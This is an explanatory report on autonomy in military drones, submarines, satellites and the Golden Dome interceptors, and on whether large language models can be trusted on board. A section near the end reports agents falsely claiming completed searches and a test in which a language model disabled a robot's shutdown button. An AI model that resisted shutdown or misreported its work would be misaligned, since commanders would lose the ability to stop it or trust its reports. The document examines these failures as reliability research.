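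Satellite navigation fails under water, so a submarine estimates its position from its own motion, and the error grows with distance. An error of 0.1% of the distance travelled would put it a kilometre off course after 1,000 kilometres. The onboard software therefore has to decide when to compare the seabed with a stored map and when to risk going up for a satellite fix. It must also manage the battery, avoid obstacles such as fishing nets, and respond to faults. Not all of these jobs need trained models, but people on shore cannot do any of them while the submarine is deep and out of contact.

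Underwater vehicles can share some software with surface ships. HII says in Marine Technology News' *U.S. Navy Selects HII USV to Advance to At-Sea Testing* (2026) that Odyssey also runs on its much smaller REMUS underwater vehicles. Underwater vehicles still need a different navigation layer, since cameras and radar are of little use underwater.

Boeing's Orca, built for the US Navy, is one of two large uncrewed submarines with publicly stated military tasks. It is about 85 feet long with its payload section. The Navy wants it to lay mines secretly, including the Hammerhead, a planned mine that would sit on the seabed and release a torpedo at passing submarines. To place such a mine, Orca has to navigate accurately and avoid detection, but it doesn't have to recognise a target, because the mine does that later. In 2023, the Navy planned to buy one Orca a year from 2026 to 2028, at $113 million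 to $118 million each, if testing went well (O'Rourke, 2023, *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles*).

Ghost Shark, from Anduril's Australian branch, has a broader role. In September 2025, Australia announced a A$1.7 billion programme to buy dozens of them for intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and strike. The submarine can seldom communicate, but for surveillance it can record what its sensors detect and report later. Strikes are harder because, although a person could choose a fixed target before departure, a ship may have moved by the time the submarine arrives. The submarine would then have to contact its operators, abandon the attack, or identify the ship by itself. Australia has said little publicly about which of these it intends.

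### Ships as data centres for smaller drones

A large ship can also run models for aircraft and boats that are too small to carry them. The US Navy tried this around the time of an Atlantic exercise in which it sank the retired frigate *Simpson*, on or about 28 September 2025. Defense One's *The Navy used drones to sink a retired warship* (2026) reports that the crewed warship *Cooperstown* launched four aerial drones and one uncrewed boat, which together made three of the strikes on the frigate. People on shore did most of the coordination.

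The experiment used a portable data centre from the company Armada, with software for recognising objects in images and tracking activity at sea. The Navy set it up in Norfolk, Virginia, and eventually moved it onto the *Cooperstown*. Because of a hurricane and other delays, it processed little of the exercise data. A spokesperson called it "an excellent proof of concept", and the ship carried the data centre on the next part of its deployment. The trial shows that engineers can connect a portable data centre to a warship's power and networks, but not that the data centre can find targets for drones during an attack.

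The drones' images also helped train the Navy's recognition model. One drone photographed more than 20 naval vessels sailing close together, which the Navy said improved the model much faster than separate flights over less crowded water would have. In principle, a ship with enough computing power could retrain a detector at sea and load it onto its drones before their next flight. A group of ships could then adapt to a new enemy vessel without waiting for a data centre on land, but they would have less time to test the detector.

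The ship's radio has to reach the drones for any of this to work. The Earth's curvature limits a direct link to about 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres, where h₁ and h₂ are the antenna heights in metres. A ship with an antenna 25 metres up can reach a drone at 1,000 metres from about 150 kilometres away. It can reach a small boat with a 4-metre mast from only about 29 kilometres, unless an aircraft or satellite relays the signal. The delay over these distances is negligible, but an enemy can jam the link or trace it to the ship. Communications can also be disrupted without an enemy. During the exercise, the Navy paused most drone flights for a few days because of suspected interference.

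An uncrewed ship could also host a data centre. Gassler and Trinque describe plans to fit the new vessels with sensors, communication relays, weapons and other payloads in standard shipping containers. According to MarineLink's *U.S. Navy Selects Saronic for Sea Testing of MUSV Marketplace Program* (2026), Saronic's 180-foot Marauder can carry 150 tonnes. A container of servers weighs far less than that. Like the engines, the servers would need built-in spares and automatic fault recovery, because nobody would be aboard to replace a failed power supply.

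## What do military satellites run?

Military satellites mostly run narrow software that turns sensor readings into short reports. Language models have also run in orbit, but in civilian demonstrations. Satellites that carry interceptors to shoot down missiles are still prototypes, which the United States hopes to demonstrate in 2028. A sensing satellite needs only a modest processor, and an interceptor needs a small one that reacts very fast. Only an orbital data centre, a satellite that does computing for others, needs the kind of hardware that runs large language models on the ground.

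### From infrared images to tracks

The Space Development Agency, part of the U.S. Space Force, is building a network of missile-tracking satellites in low orbit. The U.S. Space Force (2026) announced in July that the agency had ordered 36 more for about $1.75 billion, or nearly $49 million each. Such satellites carry infrared cameras that detect the heat of rocket engines.

Suppose a camera has 4 million pixels, stores 14 bits for each and takes ten pictures a second. It produces 560 megabits a second, nearly all of it images of land, sea and cloud. Onboard software can subtract an average of recent pictures from each new one, which largely removes the background. It then keeps the pixels that are still brighter than a threshold and groups neighbouring ones into one detection. If noise pushes one pixel in a million over the threshold, the camera will produce 40 false detections a second,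 so the software also checks that each detection moves as a rocket would over several pictures.

A tracking filter links the detections. It predicts where the object should be in the next picture and then corrects the prediction:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is the variance of the prediction divided by the sum of the variances of the prediction and the measurement. If the prediction is uncertain by 20 metres and the measurement by 30, K is 400 ÷ (400 + 900), or 0.31. The filter then moves its estimate about a third of the way towards the measurement.

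Because infrared cameras don't measure distance, two satellites in different places have to combine their lines of sight to find the missile's position. The resulting track, with a position, a velocity and their uncertainties, might take 1,000 bits. Sending ten updates a second would take 10 kilobits per second, 56,000 times less than the raw images, which eases the shortage of downlink capacity described earlier.

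Engineers have used all these methods for decades, and none of them needs machine learning. A small neural network could help tell a rocket's exhaust from sunlight glinting off a cloud, or tell types of missile apart by how their brightness changes. The Space Force has published little about which methods its satellites use.

Some civilian satellites have run small neural networks. The European Space Agency's Φ-sat-1, launched in 2020, used a low-power chip to identify and discard cloudy images. In a 2025 NASA test, a briefcase-sized satellite looked ahead along its orbit, detected clouds, and chose within 90 seconds where to point its camera. A military satellite could use the same approach to take a closer look at a ship.

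### Data-centre chips and language models in orbit

Several organisations put much larger models into orbit in 2025.

| Project | Computer | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Space Llama, by Booz Allen Hamilton and Meta | A commercial server on the International Space Station | A version of Llama 3.2 for looking up documents |
| Three-Body constellation, by Zhejiang Lab and ADA Space (China) | 12 satellites, each with up to 744 trillion operations a second | An 8-billion-parameter model for processing satellite data |
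| Starcloud-1, by the US company Starcloud | One NVIDIA H100 accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory | Google's Gemma, plus a tiny language model trained in orbit on Shakespeare |

ADA Space also uploaded Alibaba's general-purpose model Qwen3 to its satellites that year. The company sent up questions and got the answers back within two minutes.

A Three-Body satellite has somewhat less computing power than a single Jetson Thor, the robot module described earlier, so its 8-billion-parameter model is about the size one would expect. The H100 is a data-centre chip, and its memory could hold a model of well over 100 billion parameters at 4 bits each. These projects show that language models can run in space, but not that one can interpret a missile warning. No armed force relied on any of them, though one could buy the same hardware. Booz Allen also has a contract to develop space-based interceptors.

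Planned systems are far larger. SpaceX has asked US regulators for permission to launch a million satellites as an orbital data centre, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Data Centers in Space Could Enable Golden Dome*, and Google expects to launch test satellites for its Project Suncatcher in 2027. Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* reports that SpaceX's first Starmind satellite, due in late 2027, will carry a version of an NVIDIA system that fills a rack on the ground. Starcloud plans to send a prototype to lunar orbit in 2028 (Boyle, 2026, *Starcloud's AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit*). It has raised $250 million to run AI models in orbit, but Dina (2026) notes in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* that the company may struggle to book launches once SpaceX retires the Falcon 9 rocket in 2028.

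US officials want orbital computing for Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield. James O'Brien, who heads the satellite communications division at US Space Command, told a conference in March 2026 that he couldn't see Golden Dome without it. His main argument was that processing data in space reduces delay, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. Matt Sieber of the antenna maker Kymeta added that hypersonic weapons can manoeuvre, so defenders need very rapid updates on the weapons' positions.

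The amount of data is a better argument than signal delay for processing missile-defence data in orbit. Raw images can wait a long time for a ground station or a free link, while even the half-second delay of a geostationary link is trivial in an interception that lasts minutes. An orbital data centre could also keep working if an enemy destroyed or jammed the ground stations.

### Getting rid of heat

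There is no air or water in orbit to carry heat away from a computer, so a satellite can only lose heat by radiating it as infrared light. The amount depends on the temperature of the radiator in kelvins:

watts per square metre = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × temperature⁴

At 300 K (27°C), a panel with an emissivity of 0.9, meaning it radiates 90% as much heat as a perfect radiator, sheds about 413 watts per square metre from each side. Ignoring heat absorbed from sunlight, shedding one kilowatt therefore takes about 2.4 square metres of radiating surface, or a panel of about 1.2 square metres if both sides face dark space.

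| Computer | Power | Radiating surface at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor module | 130 W | 0.3 m² |
| One H200 accelerator | 700 W | 1.7 m² |
| Server with eight H200s | 10 kW | 24 m² |
| Rack with 72 recent accelerators | 120 kW | 290 m² |

Sunlight greatly reduces the heat a radiator can remove. A white radiator that faces the Sun and absorbs 20% of its light takes in 272 watts per square metre, which leaves 141 watts per square metre of cooling. Removing one kilowatt of heat then takes about 7 square metres of radiator. Designers avoid most of this heating by turning radiators edge-on to the Sun, but the Earth also warms any surface that faces it.

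A hotter radiator can be much smaller because at 350 K it sheds 766 watts per square metre, nearly twice as much. But 350 K is 77°C, only 3°C below the Thor module's limit, which would leave hardly any temperature difference to move heat from the module to the radiator.

The computer also needs about 2.5 square metres of solar panel per kilowatt in full sunlight, and more if the satellite spends part of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. A small satellite can work within both limits by running its computer in bursts. A 700-watt chip that runs for 10 minutes of a 95-minute orbit gives off an average of 74 watts of heat, which the satellite's structure can store and release slowly.

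Orbital data centres are meant to run all the time. In *Data Centers in Space*, a sceptical blog post, Rising (2026) says Starcloud has proposed 88,000 satellites with a combined 20 gigawatts of computing, or 227 kilowatts each. Shedding that much heat at 300 K would take a double-sided radiator slightly larger than a tennis court. An enemy could easily see and hit a radiator of that size, which matters more to an armed force than to a company.

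### Radiation and how to survive it

Fast particles from the Sun, deep space and the radiation belts around the Earth constantly pass through a satellite. One particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1. It can also cause a short circuit inside a chip, called latch-up, which may destroy the chip unless a protective circuit quickly cuts the power. Over several years, the accumulated radiation dose also degrades the transistors.

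A single flipped bit can badly distort a neural network. If a weight of 0.01 is stored in the common 16-bit format, a flip in the most significant bit of its exponent multiplies it by 65,536, to about 655. A flip does less harm to a 4-bit weight because it has so few possible values, but a flip in one of the shared scale factors of NVIDIA's 4-bit format alters 16 weights.

Engineers combine several defences:

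- Shielding: a few millimetres of aluminium stop most electrons and slow protons, but the fastest particles go straight through.
- Error-correcting memory: 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data let the computer repair any single flip and detect any two. Software rereads the memory regularly to repair each flip before a second one hits the same group.
- Redundant voting: three computers do the same calculation and the majority wins. If each goes wrong independently once in 1,000 runs, at least two will go wrong together only about three times in a million.

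Running three identical networks and taking a majority vote of their outputs triples power use and heat. Voting also doesn't correct the model's own errors, because all three networks will make the same mistake when given the same image, such as identifying a cloud as a missile.

Manufacturers also make chips that resist radiation by design, but these are far slower than ordinary ones. The RAD750, which controls NASA's Curiosity and Perseverance rovers, runs at no more than 200 megahertz. Ordinary AI chips may withstand more radiation than engineers used to assume. Google tested one of its accelerators in a proton beam to prepare for Suncatcher. The memory, the most sensitive part, began to show irregularities at about 2,000 rads, nearly three times the dose Google expects a shielded chip to receive in five years in low orbit.

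That margin might disappear in a war. Stein and colleagues note that a nuclear explosion in low orbit would damage satellites within its line of sight and strengthen the radiation belts, which would harm other satellites later. US officials have said that Russia is working on a nuclear weapon to put in orbit.

### Golden Dome's interceptors

In April 2026, the Space Force announced 20 agreements, worth up to $3.2 billion in total, with 12 companies to develop space-based interceptors. According to SatNews, the companies include SpaceX, Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, and each must demonstrate a working prototype by 2028.

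The money is paid out as prizes at four stages, or "gates". General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, described them in Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*:

1. Finish the design and test the components.
2. Build something that can go into space.
3. Prove that it works there.
4. Prove that it works as part of Golden Dome.

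All 12 companies had passed Gate One by August 2026. Gate One included moving data from sensors to interceptors and testing propulsion on the ground, although requirements varied by company. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that flight tests for Gate Two will begin in 2027. Each team that passes will receive $126 million, and the first to do so will get another $40 million. Guetlein says he will decide on production only after Gate Four, and only if the weapons are affordable and companies can build them in large numbers.

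An interceptor spends years attached to a satellite that provides it with power, heating and communications. The satellite manufacturer Apex calls its version an "Orbital Magazine". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Startup Apex Latest to Plan Golden Dome Demo* reports that each costs about $6 million to $10 million and that Apex's larger model can carry up to six interceptors.

Guetlein wants AI mainly for the command network that connects Golden Dome's radars, satellites and weapons. The network has to combine their data, choose the best weapon for each threat, direct the shot and assess the damage. These jobs could run on the ground or in an orbital data centre, and Guetlein has not said what kinds of model they will use.

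The interceptor's own computer has a narrower but possibly harder job. It has to guide the interceptor into the missile's dim body, just ahead of a far brighter exhaust plume, while the missile accelerates and perhaps swerves. Lamb, Grego and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense*, a report for the American Physical Society, say nobody has yet demonstrated a solution. Their baseline interceptor responds in less than a tenth of a second. At a closing speed of 10 kilometres a second, the gap shrinks by up to a kilometre in that time. A trained image model might help find the body, but it would have to be small and fast.

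### How many seconds are left for a person?

A boost-phase interception has to succeed while the missile's engines are still burning. Lamb and colleagues calculated the timing for two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, which burns out much sooner.

| Event | Hwasong-15 | Hwasong-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile leaves the ground | 0 s | 0 s |
| Satellites detect it with confidence | 45 s | 30 s |
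| Computers know its path well enough to fire | 65 s | 45 s |
| Last moment for a useful hit | 285 s | 165 s |
| Time left for deciding and flying | 220 s | 120 s |

These figures favour the defence. Protecting the northern United States would take away another 10 seconds, and protecting Alaska 20 to 25.

The interceptor's flight takes up most of the remaining time, so the basic design in the report leaves none for a human decision. Any added decision time would let people check whether the missile is really intercontinental, whether it is a decoy, and whether the defence system is working properly.

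A rough formula shows how much reach each second of decision time costs. An interceptor that takes about 40 seconds to reach 4 kilometres a second covers:

distance in kilometres = 4 × (flight time in seconds − 20)

This gives 800 kilometres against the Hwasong-15 and 400 against the Hwasong-18. Allowing 30 seconds for a decision reduces the distances to 680 and 280 kilometres. Lamb and colleagues use a fuller model that gives a longer distance (about 1,000 kilometres in the first case), but the simple formula explains most of the pattern in their results. The area each interceptor can guard is proportional to the square of the distance, so halving the distance requires four times as many interceptors in orbit.

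| Interceptors needed to stop one salvo | No decision time | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

A defence against ten solid-fuelled missiles would thus need 20,000 more interceptors to give people half a minute to think. The totals also assume that every shot hits. There is no time to see a miss and try again. A 2003 study by the American Physical Society found that the defence "could fire only once", according to Physics Today's *APS study points to severe limits on boost phase missile defense*. A commander who wanted two chances would have to fire two interceptors together at each missile, which roughly doubles the totals.

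Guetlein wants operators to be able to choose the amount of automation, "from none to fully automated". They could have a real choice against slower threats, but in the boost phase, choosing no automation would be close to switching the interceptors off unless people had authorised the shot in advance.

Lamb and colleagues suggest that machine learning and better sensors might help estimate a missile's path faster, although nobody has measured by how much. By the simple formula, saving 10 seconds against a Hwasong-18 would extend the interceptor's range from 400 to 440 kilometres and cut the number of interceptors needed by about 17%. The Pentagon could instead give the person deciding those 10 seconds, but it would then have to pay for the larger constellation.

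### Brilliant Pebbles

The United States planned something very similar in the late 1980s. Brilliant Pebbles was part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. Each "pebble" was a small interceptor inside a protective satellite called a life jacket. The pebble carried its own sensors, so it did not need separate satellites to detect launches and direct it to a target. The first phase would have put 4,600 pebbles in orbit. Stein and colleagues cite estimates that each interceptor would have weighed about 40 to 45 kilograms, with its cameras and computer together weighing just over 1 kilogram.

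The pebbles' designer expected them to cost $1.1 million to $1.4 million each, or about $3 million today. The government cancelled the programme in 1993, before any went into service. Crippen, then director of the Congressional Budget Office, later wrote to Congress that little work on space-based interceptors had followed. Some of the technology flew to the Moon in 1994 on Clementine, a NASA and Pentagon probe that weighed 424 kilograms with fuel. Clementine had a different mission, but its weight suggests the estimates for the pebbles were optimistic.

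Airforce Technology's *Sensor to shooter* (2026) traces Golden Dome's orbital data centres directly to Brilliant Pebbles. But a pebble carried the sensors and computer it needed to find a target, while Golden Dome's interceptors can get help from tracking satellites and a shared command network. That allows simpler weapons and better-informed decisions, but an enemy may be able to disable many interceptors by attacking the network.

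### Cost, numbers and countermeasures

The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a national missile defence of the kind Trump ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with interceptors in orbit accounting for 60% of the total. The orbital layer would have 7,800 satellites and could engage ten missiles at once. Each satellite would cost $22 million and last about five years before air resistance brought it down, so maintaining the constellation for 20 years would take about 30,000 satellites, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*.

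Guetlein's figure is $185 billion over ten years, and he says outside analysts do not understand the design. He may be right, since the budget office had to invent its own design. But the Pentagon refused the office's requests for briefings, according to the Arms Control Association, so outsiders cannot check his figure. The two estimates also cover different periods and perhaps different systems.

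The recent fall in launch prices, which supporters often cite, helps less than one might expect. The budget office already assumed a very low price of $500 a kilogram, and launches made up less than 5% of the interceptor layer's cost. The price of each satellite matters far more. Stein and colleagues deliberately used a low price of $1.3 million for each interceptor, and noted that the interceptor on a recent ship-launched missile, the SM-3 Block IIA, suggests a much higher one.

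An attacker can also add missiles more cheaply than the defence can add interceptors. The budget office's constellation has 780 satellites for each missile it can engage, at a total cost of about $17 billion. Lamb and colleagues estimate that one more missile costs about $20 million. Even if mass production made the satellites ten times cheaper, the attacker would still have a large cost advantage.

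The number of satellites needed is a weaker objection to space-based missile interceptors than it was in 1990. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that SpaceX's Starlink network already has more than 10,000 satellites. But Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute argues in Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* that scale is still the biggest hurdle, because thousands of weapons have to work together as one system. He estimates that it would take 1,900 interceptors to get an average of two shots at a single missile anywhere on Earth.

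Countermeasures are a more serious problem, and fast automation makes some of them more effective. An enemy could launch cheap, unarmed rockets whose exhaust looks like that of a nuclear missile. Stein and colleagues warn that a system designed to fire within seconds would be more likely to waste its interceptors on these decoys. An enemy could also shoot down a few satellites shortly before an attack and send its missiles through the gap. Even a successful hit may leave the warhead intact, and it could then fall on a country along the missile's path.

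Supporters reply that a defence need not be perfect to be useful. Lockheed Martin, which is competing for the contract, argues that one early hit can destroy several warheads before they separate, and that an enemy is less likely to attack if it doubts it will succeed. The Hudson Institute's *Space and the Right to Self Defense* makes a similar case for adding interceptors in orbit to the defences on land and at sea. The argument is strongest for defence against a country with few missiles and weak for defence against Russia or China, which could overwhelm the system with the missiles they already have. Guetlein said in September 2026 that Golden Dome would give priority to stopping attacks by countries with few missiles and surprise strikes on US leaders.

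Critics also fear that putting interceptors in orbit will start an arms race there. General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, told reporters in February 2026 that adversaries had "already put interceptors in space". When TWZ asked for details, a spokesperson cited anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground and the air, and a Chinese satellite with a grappling arm, neither of which is a constellation of weapons for destroying missiles in flight.

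Funding may settle the matter before the flight tests do. Trump asked Congress for another $18 billion for Golden Dome in 2027, but the Senate majority leader indicated in September that Congress was unlikely to provide it. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that work is continuing with money from the 2026 budget. *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (Waterman, 2026) describes the programme's close association with Trump as a further risk, alongside its cost and partisan disputes. The demonstration is due in 2028, a presidential election year, so a new administration could have to decide whether to build thousands more.

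## Would language models and other large models be useful and reliable on board?

Large models can already turn a plain-English order into a plan for several vehicles. The evidence that they could choose targets reliably without a person is much weaker. The clearest public case is a demonstration that Scout AI, a Californian start-up, released in February 2026. A person entered a short order, and an off-road vehicle and its drones found a truck and blew it up. WIRED first reported the test in *This Defense Company Made AI Agents That Blow Things Up*.

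### How Scout AI divided the work

Scout AI calls its software Fury. TechSpot describes three layers, each of which gives orders to the one below.

| Layer | Parameters | Location | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | More than 100 billion | Off the vehicles | Interprets the order and gives each vehicle a task |
| Vehicle agents | About 10 billion each | Ground vehicle and drones | Work out how to do the task |
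| Control software | Not published | Ground vehicle and drones | Steers, drives and keeps the drones stable |

According to WIRED, the planner can run in a secure cloud or on a disconnected computer at the site. The demonstration therefore put models of about 10 billion parameters on board, not the planner's larger model. This fits the limits calculated earlier, since a 10-billion-parameter model runs about ten times as fast on a robot's computer as a dense 100-billion-parameter model.

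According to Scout AI (2026), the planner reads the technical documentation for each vehicle and writes instructions that the vehicle's existing software accepts. The instructions are in JSON, a text format with named fields, such as the task, the area and the maximum height. The company says it does not need to modify the autopilot, so a drone still flies on software that engineers can test separately. But if the planner picks the wrong truck, a good autopilot will still fly the drone to it accurately.

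Flaherty explains in *Swarm control* that Fury is a vision-language-action model, which takes in video and a text instruction and outputs actions directly. Such a model typically cuts each picture into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers, as it does with words. It can then connect the words "red vehicle" with the part of the picture that shows one. In one common design, the model outputs actions as tokens, the same units it uses for text. If a vehicle can steer 30 degrees either way, the designers might divide that range into 256 steps of about a quarter of a degree, and the model picks a step as it would pick a word. If each command takes seven tokens, a model that produces 55 tokens a second can issue about eight commands a second. That may be enough to drive along a dirt road, but a small drone needs hundreds of corrections a second to stay level, so faster software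 has to make them.

Developers train these models on recordings that pair camera images and an instruction with a human driver's actions. They usually start from a model already trained on text and pictures from the internet, so the finished model may recognise things that never appeared in the driving recordings, such as a fire engine or a collapsed bridge, which a small detector could not do.

The US Army is trying Fury on its Infantry Squad Vehicles, which are light trucks. Scout AI (2025) announced a 16-month contract in August 2025, after which the Army may buy up to $150 million worth of units. The system uses only cameras, which are cheap and, unlike radar, send out no signal for an enemy to detect. But if the model misreads an image, the vehicle has no other sensor to rely on.

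### What happened on the test range

The demonstration used real vehicles and a real explosive, and Scout AI says that nobody scripted the movements or drove by hand. It is good evidence that models can coordinate different machines from one order, but a single success is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that fails half the time could easily produce one. Scout AI has not said how many attempts it made. The public accounts mention no decoys, jamming or civilians near the truck. The company told WIRED that it needed at least another year of development before deployment.

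Accounts of the human role differ. Scout AI's February release says that the planner submitted its plan to a commander for approval and that a person supervised throughout. TechSpot reports that the drone attacked "without real-time human intervention". A later company announcement, carried by Intelligence Community News, calls the test "a fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission".

All three descriptions could be true if the commander approved the plan once and the software did the rest. The weapon would then be autonomous under Directive 3000.09 unless describing a truck counts as selecting a specific target. The description does select a specific target if only one truck fits it. If two similar trucks are parked side by side, the drone's model chooses between them, and the commander may have seen neither.

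### The Pentagon's $100 million prize

The Pentagon wants software of this kind for whole fleets. In January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, launched a contest with up to $100 million in awards. DIU (2026) describes an "orchestrator" that would turn a commander's voice, text or touch into instructions for uncrewed vehicles of any make. Companies must pass each stage of the contest to enter the next.

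Two sample orders in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) show how much the difficulty varies. "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" needs little more than translation, since the software has to extract five numbers and a formation name. Under the other order, vehicles hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Someone has to decide what counts as a threat and what the vehicles should do when one crosses. If the language model makes those decisions, it helps decide when force may be used.

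Some defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, should translate commands and not control what drones do, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. The Line Bravo order shows that this restriction can be hard to apply. One way to enforce it would be to have the model leave unclear fields blank and ask about them, and to have ordinary software reject any instruction outside the limits that people have set.

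The AI companies disagreed about how far to take part in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest. OpenAI's models would only translate voice commands for two competing defence companies and would not help run the swarm or choose targets, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were reportedly working on the entire project. Anthropic proposed that Claude translate orders and coordinate the fleet, but do no targeting, while humans monitored the system and could shut it down. The Pentagon did not choose its entry (The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition*). Google's entry advanced, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing*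 (2026).

The contest rules require the software to cope with broken links and state that it "may also eventually need to be run" without any cloud, so a large model may later have to run on board. The final stages are due to include finding and engaging targets. The organisers planned for the contest to last six months, but on 19 November the Pentagon was still promising to publish results when it ends (Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026)). Nobody outside the contest can yet say how often any entry misunderstands an order.

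A swarm can attack without a language model. In a Pentagon experiment in January, a leader drone directed three others into three simulated tanks almost at once. The software company Auterion told Breaking Defense that one person had designated the targets and Auterion's software had handled the rest. There are only six ways to assign three drones to three tanks, one drone per tank, so a few lines of ordinary code can compare them all and choose the quickest.

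### What a large model could add

The main attraction of language models is that a commander could state a goal instead of a list of movements. In an example from New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*, a commander says "find the red vehicle" rather than "move forward 10 meters". If the vehicle is out of sight, the software might send another drone to scout and revise the plan when that drone reports back. A programmer could write rules for this case, but would have to anticipate it and every other obstacle a mission might meet. A model that can read manuals is also useful, because armies buy drones from many makers and would otherwise have to write separate connection software for each.

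In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings, a professor of engineering at George Mason University and former Navy pilot, describes a real unforeseen event. In 2023 a Russian jet flew very close to an American MQ-9 drone, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller, and the drone was lost. It had no rules for protecting itself, and the delay on the link kept its distant crew from stepping in. An onboard model that recognized what the jet was doing might have changed the drone's course in time. But a simple rule to move away from any aircraft that comes too close might have worked just as well, and engineers could have tested it fully. Large models are most useful in cases where nobody could have written such a rule, which are also the hardest to test.

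Some situations are hard because the facts are missing. Cummings recalls a plant in Iraq that American aircraft bombed in 1991. A sign outside, in English, identified it as a baby milk factory, but the United States said the plant made biological weapons and the sign was a trick. People still argue about who was right. A language model could have listed the possibilities quickly, but it could not have worked out from general knowledge what was inside the building.

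Much of the benefit is also available without putting the large model on the weapon. A planner at a headquarters can interpret the order before take-off and send each drone a structured task. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, drones in Ukraine often work roughly this way, with a small vision model on a cheap computer making the split-second judgements and everything else happening in the cloud. A large model on board would then be needed only in the case described earlier, when a drone is cut off and facing something nobody planned for.

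### Mistakes in seeing

A model that picks out a target from camera images has to identify objects accurately. According to Cummings, vision software very commonly mislabels objects with high confidence, as when a drone's model labels a truck as a tank. That mistake may do no harm on a reconnaissance flight, but in an attack it could kill the people in the truck.

The high confidence makes such errors harder to catch, because software that sends only doubtful cases to a person for review will not send these. An enemy can also cause these errors on purpose. If one kind of paint or netting confuses a model, the enemy can use it everywhere.

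A model can also be inconsistent. As a drone circles a truck, the model may classify it as a military vehicle from one angle but not from others. Designers could require the same classification from several angles before an attack, which would remove some random errors but not an error that the model makes from every angle.

Even a small error rate matters when real targets are rare. Suppose a drone watches a road used by 1,000 civilian trucks and 10 military ones, and its model labels 98% of each kind correctly. It will flag about 10 military trucks and 20 civilian ones, so two-thirds of the trucks on its target list will be civilian. A person can catch those errors only by checking the list before the drone attacks.

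### False reports and resisting a stop

Fury consists of several agents that give each other tasks and report results, so one agent's error could spread to the rest. Cummings warns that it can be dangerous to assume that agents connected this way will correct one another's reasoning.

A drone might report a completed search after covering half the area, or confirm that a target is destroyed without checking. Other agents would then base their plans on a false report. Some false reports are easy to catch. For example, a second camera can show whether a truck is burning. But an empty field looks about the same whether or not a drone searched it properly, so a commander would need independent records such as the drone's flight path.

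A person also has to be able to stop the machine. Palisade Research, an American non-profit that studies AI risks, tested this with a robot dog that a language model directed on a patrol. A person could press a button to shut the dog down, but in some trials the model changed the robot's software so that the button would not work. Researchers disagree about why models do this. The model may have put its task first, or it may have found the instructions unclear.

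A weapon that fails to stop when told to is about as dangerous whatever the reason. The dog's model could rewrite the code that was supposed to stop it, and the fairly clear remedy is to put the stop on a separate computer that the model cannot alter. A separate stop still would not help if the model gave the operator misleading information about what it was doing, or if the stop signal had to travel over a jammed link.

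### The argument that frontier models are not ready

The head of Anthropic has made the best-known case against letting today's most capable models fire weapons without human involvement. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, issued in February as part of a contract dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei (2026) wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that take people out of the loop entirely. He also argued that without proper oversight and guardrails, which do not yet exist, such weapons cannot be relied on to show the critical judgement of professional troops.

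Amodei does not object to such weapons in principle. He calls the partly autonomous ones in Ukraine vital and says that fully autonomous ones may also prove critical to national defence. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but he says the Pentagon did not accept. The argument also does not cover older autonomous weapons such as the Phalanx gun, which contains no frontier model.

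Models have improved since February, but better scores on civilian tests would not be enough to show that they are useful and reliable on board. Transformer points out that there is no foolproof way to predict what general-purpose models will do well or badly on a battlefield.

Cummings goes further and wants governments to ban generative AI from controlling or guiding any weapon, on board or remotely, until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations (false statements presented as true). The ban would seem to cover Fury even if a commander approved each plan. Much of the paper's evidence is out of date. It cites tests in which GPT-4, released in 2023, produced a workable plan in only about 12% of attempts, and current models are far more capable.

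Cummings also says that a neural network gives a different output every time it runs on the same input, which is not generally true. Much of the variation in a chatbot's answers comes from a deliberate random choice among likely words, which engineers can switch off. Repeatable answers would make testing easier, but they would still be hard to predict, because a small change in the light could change the answer. The argument about prediction does not depend on the old test scores. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic challenges Pentagon fines after refusal to let its technology be used* (2026) reports that Cummings welcomed Anthropic's refusal but criticised the AI industry for overselling what its models can do.

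### Could specialised training close the gap?

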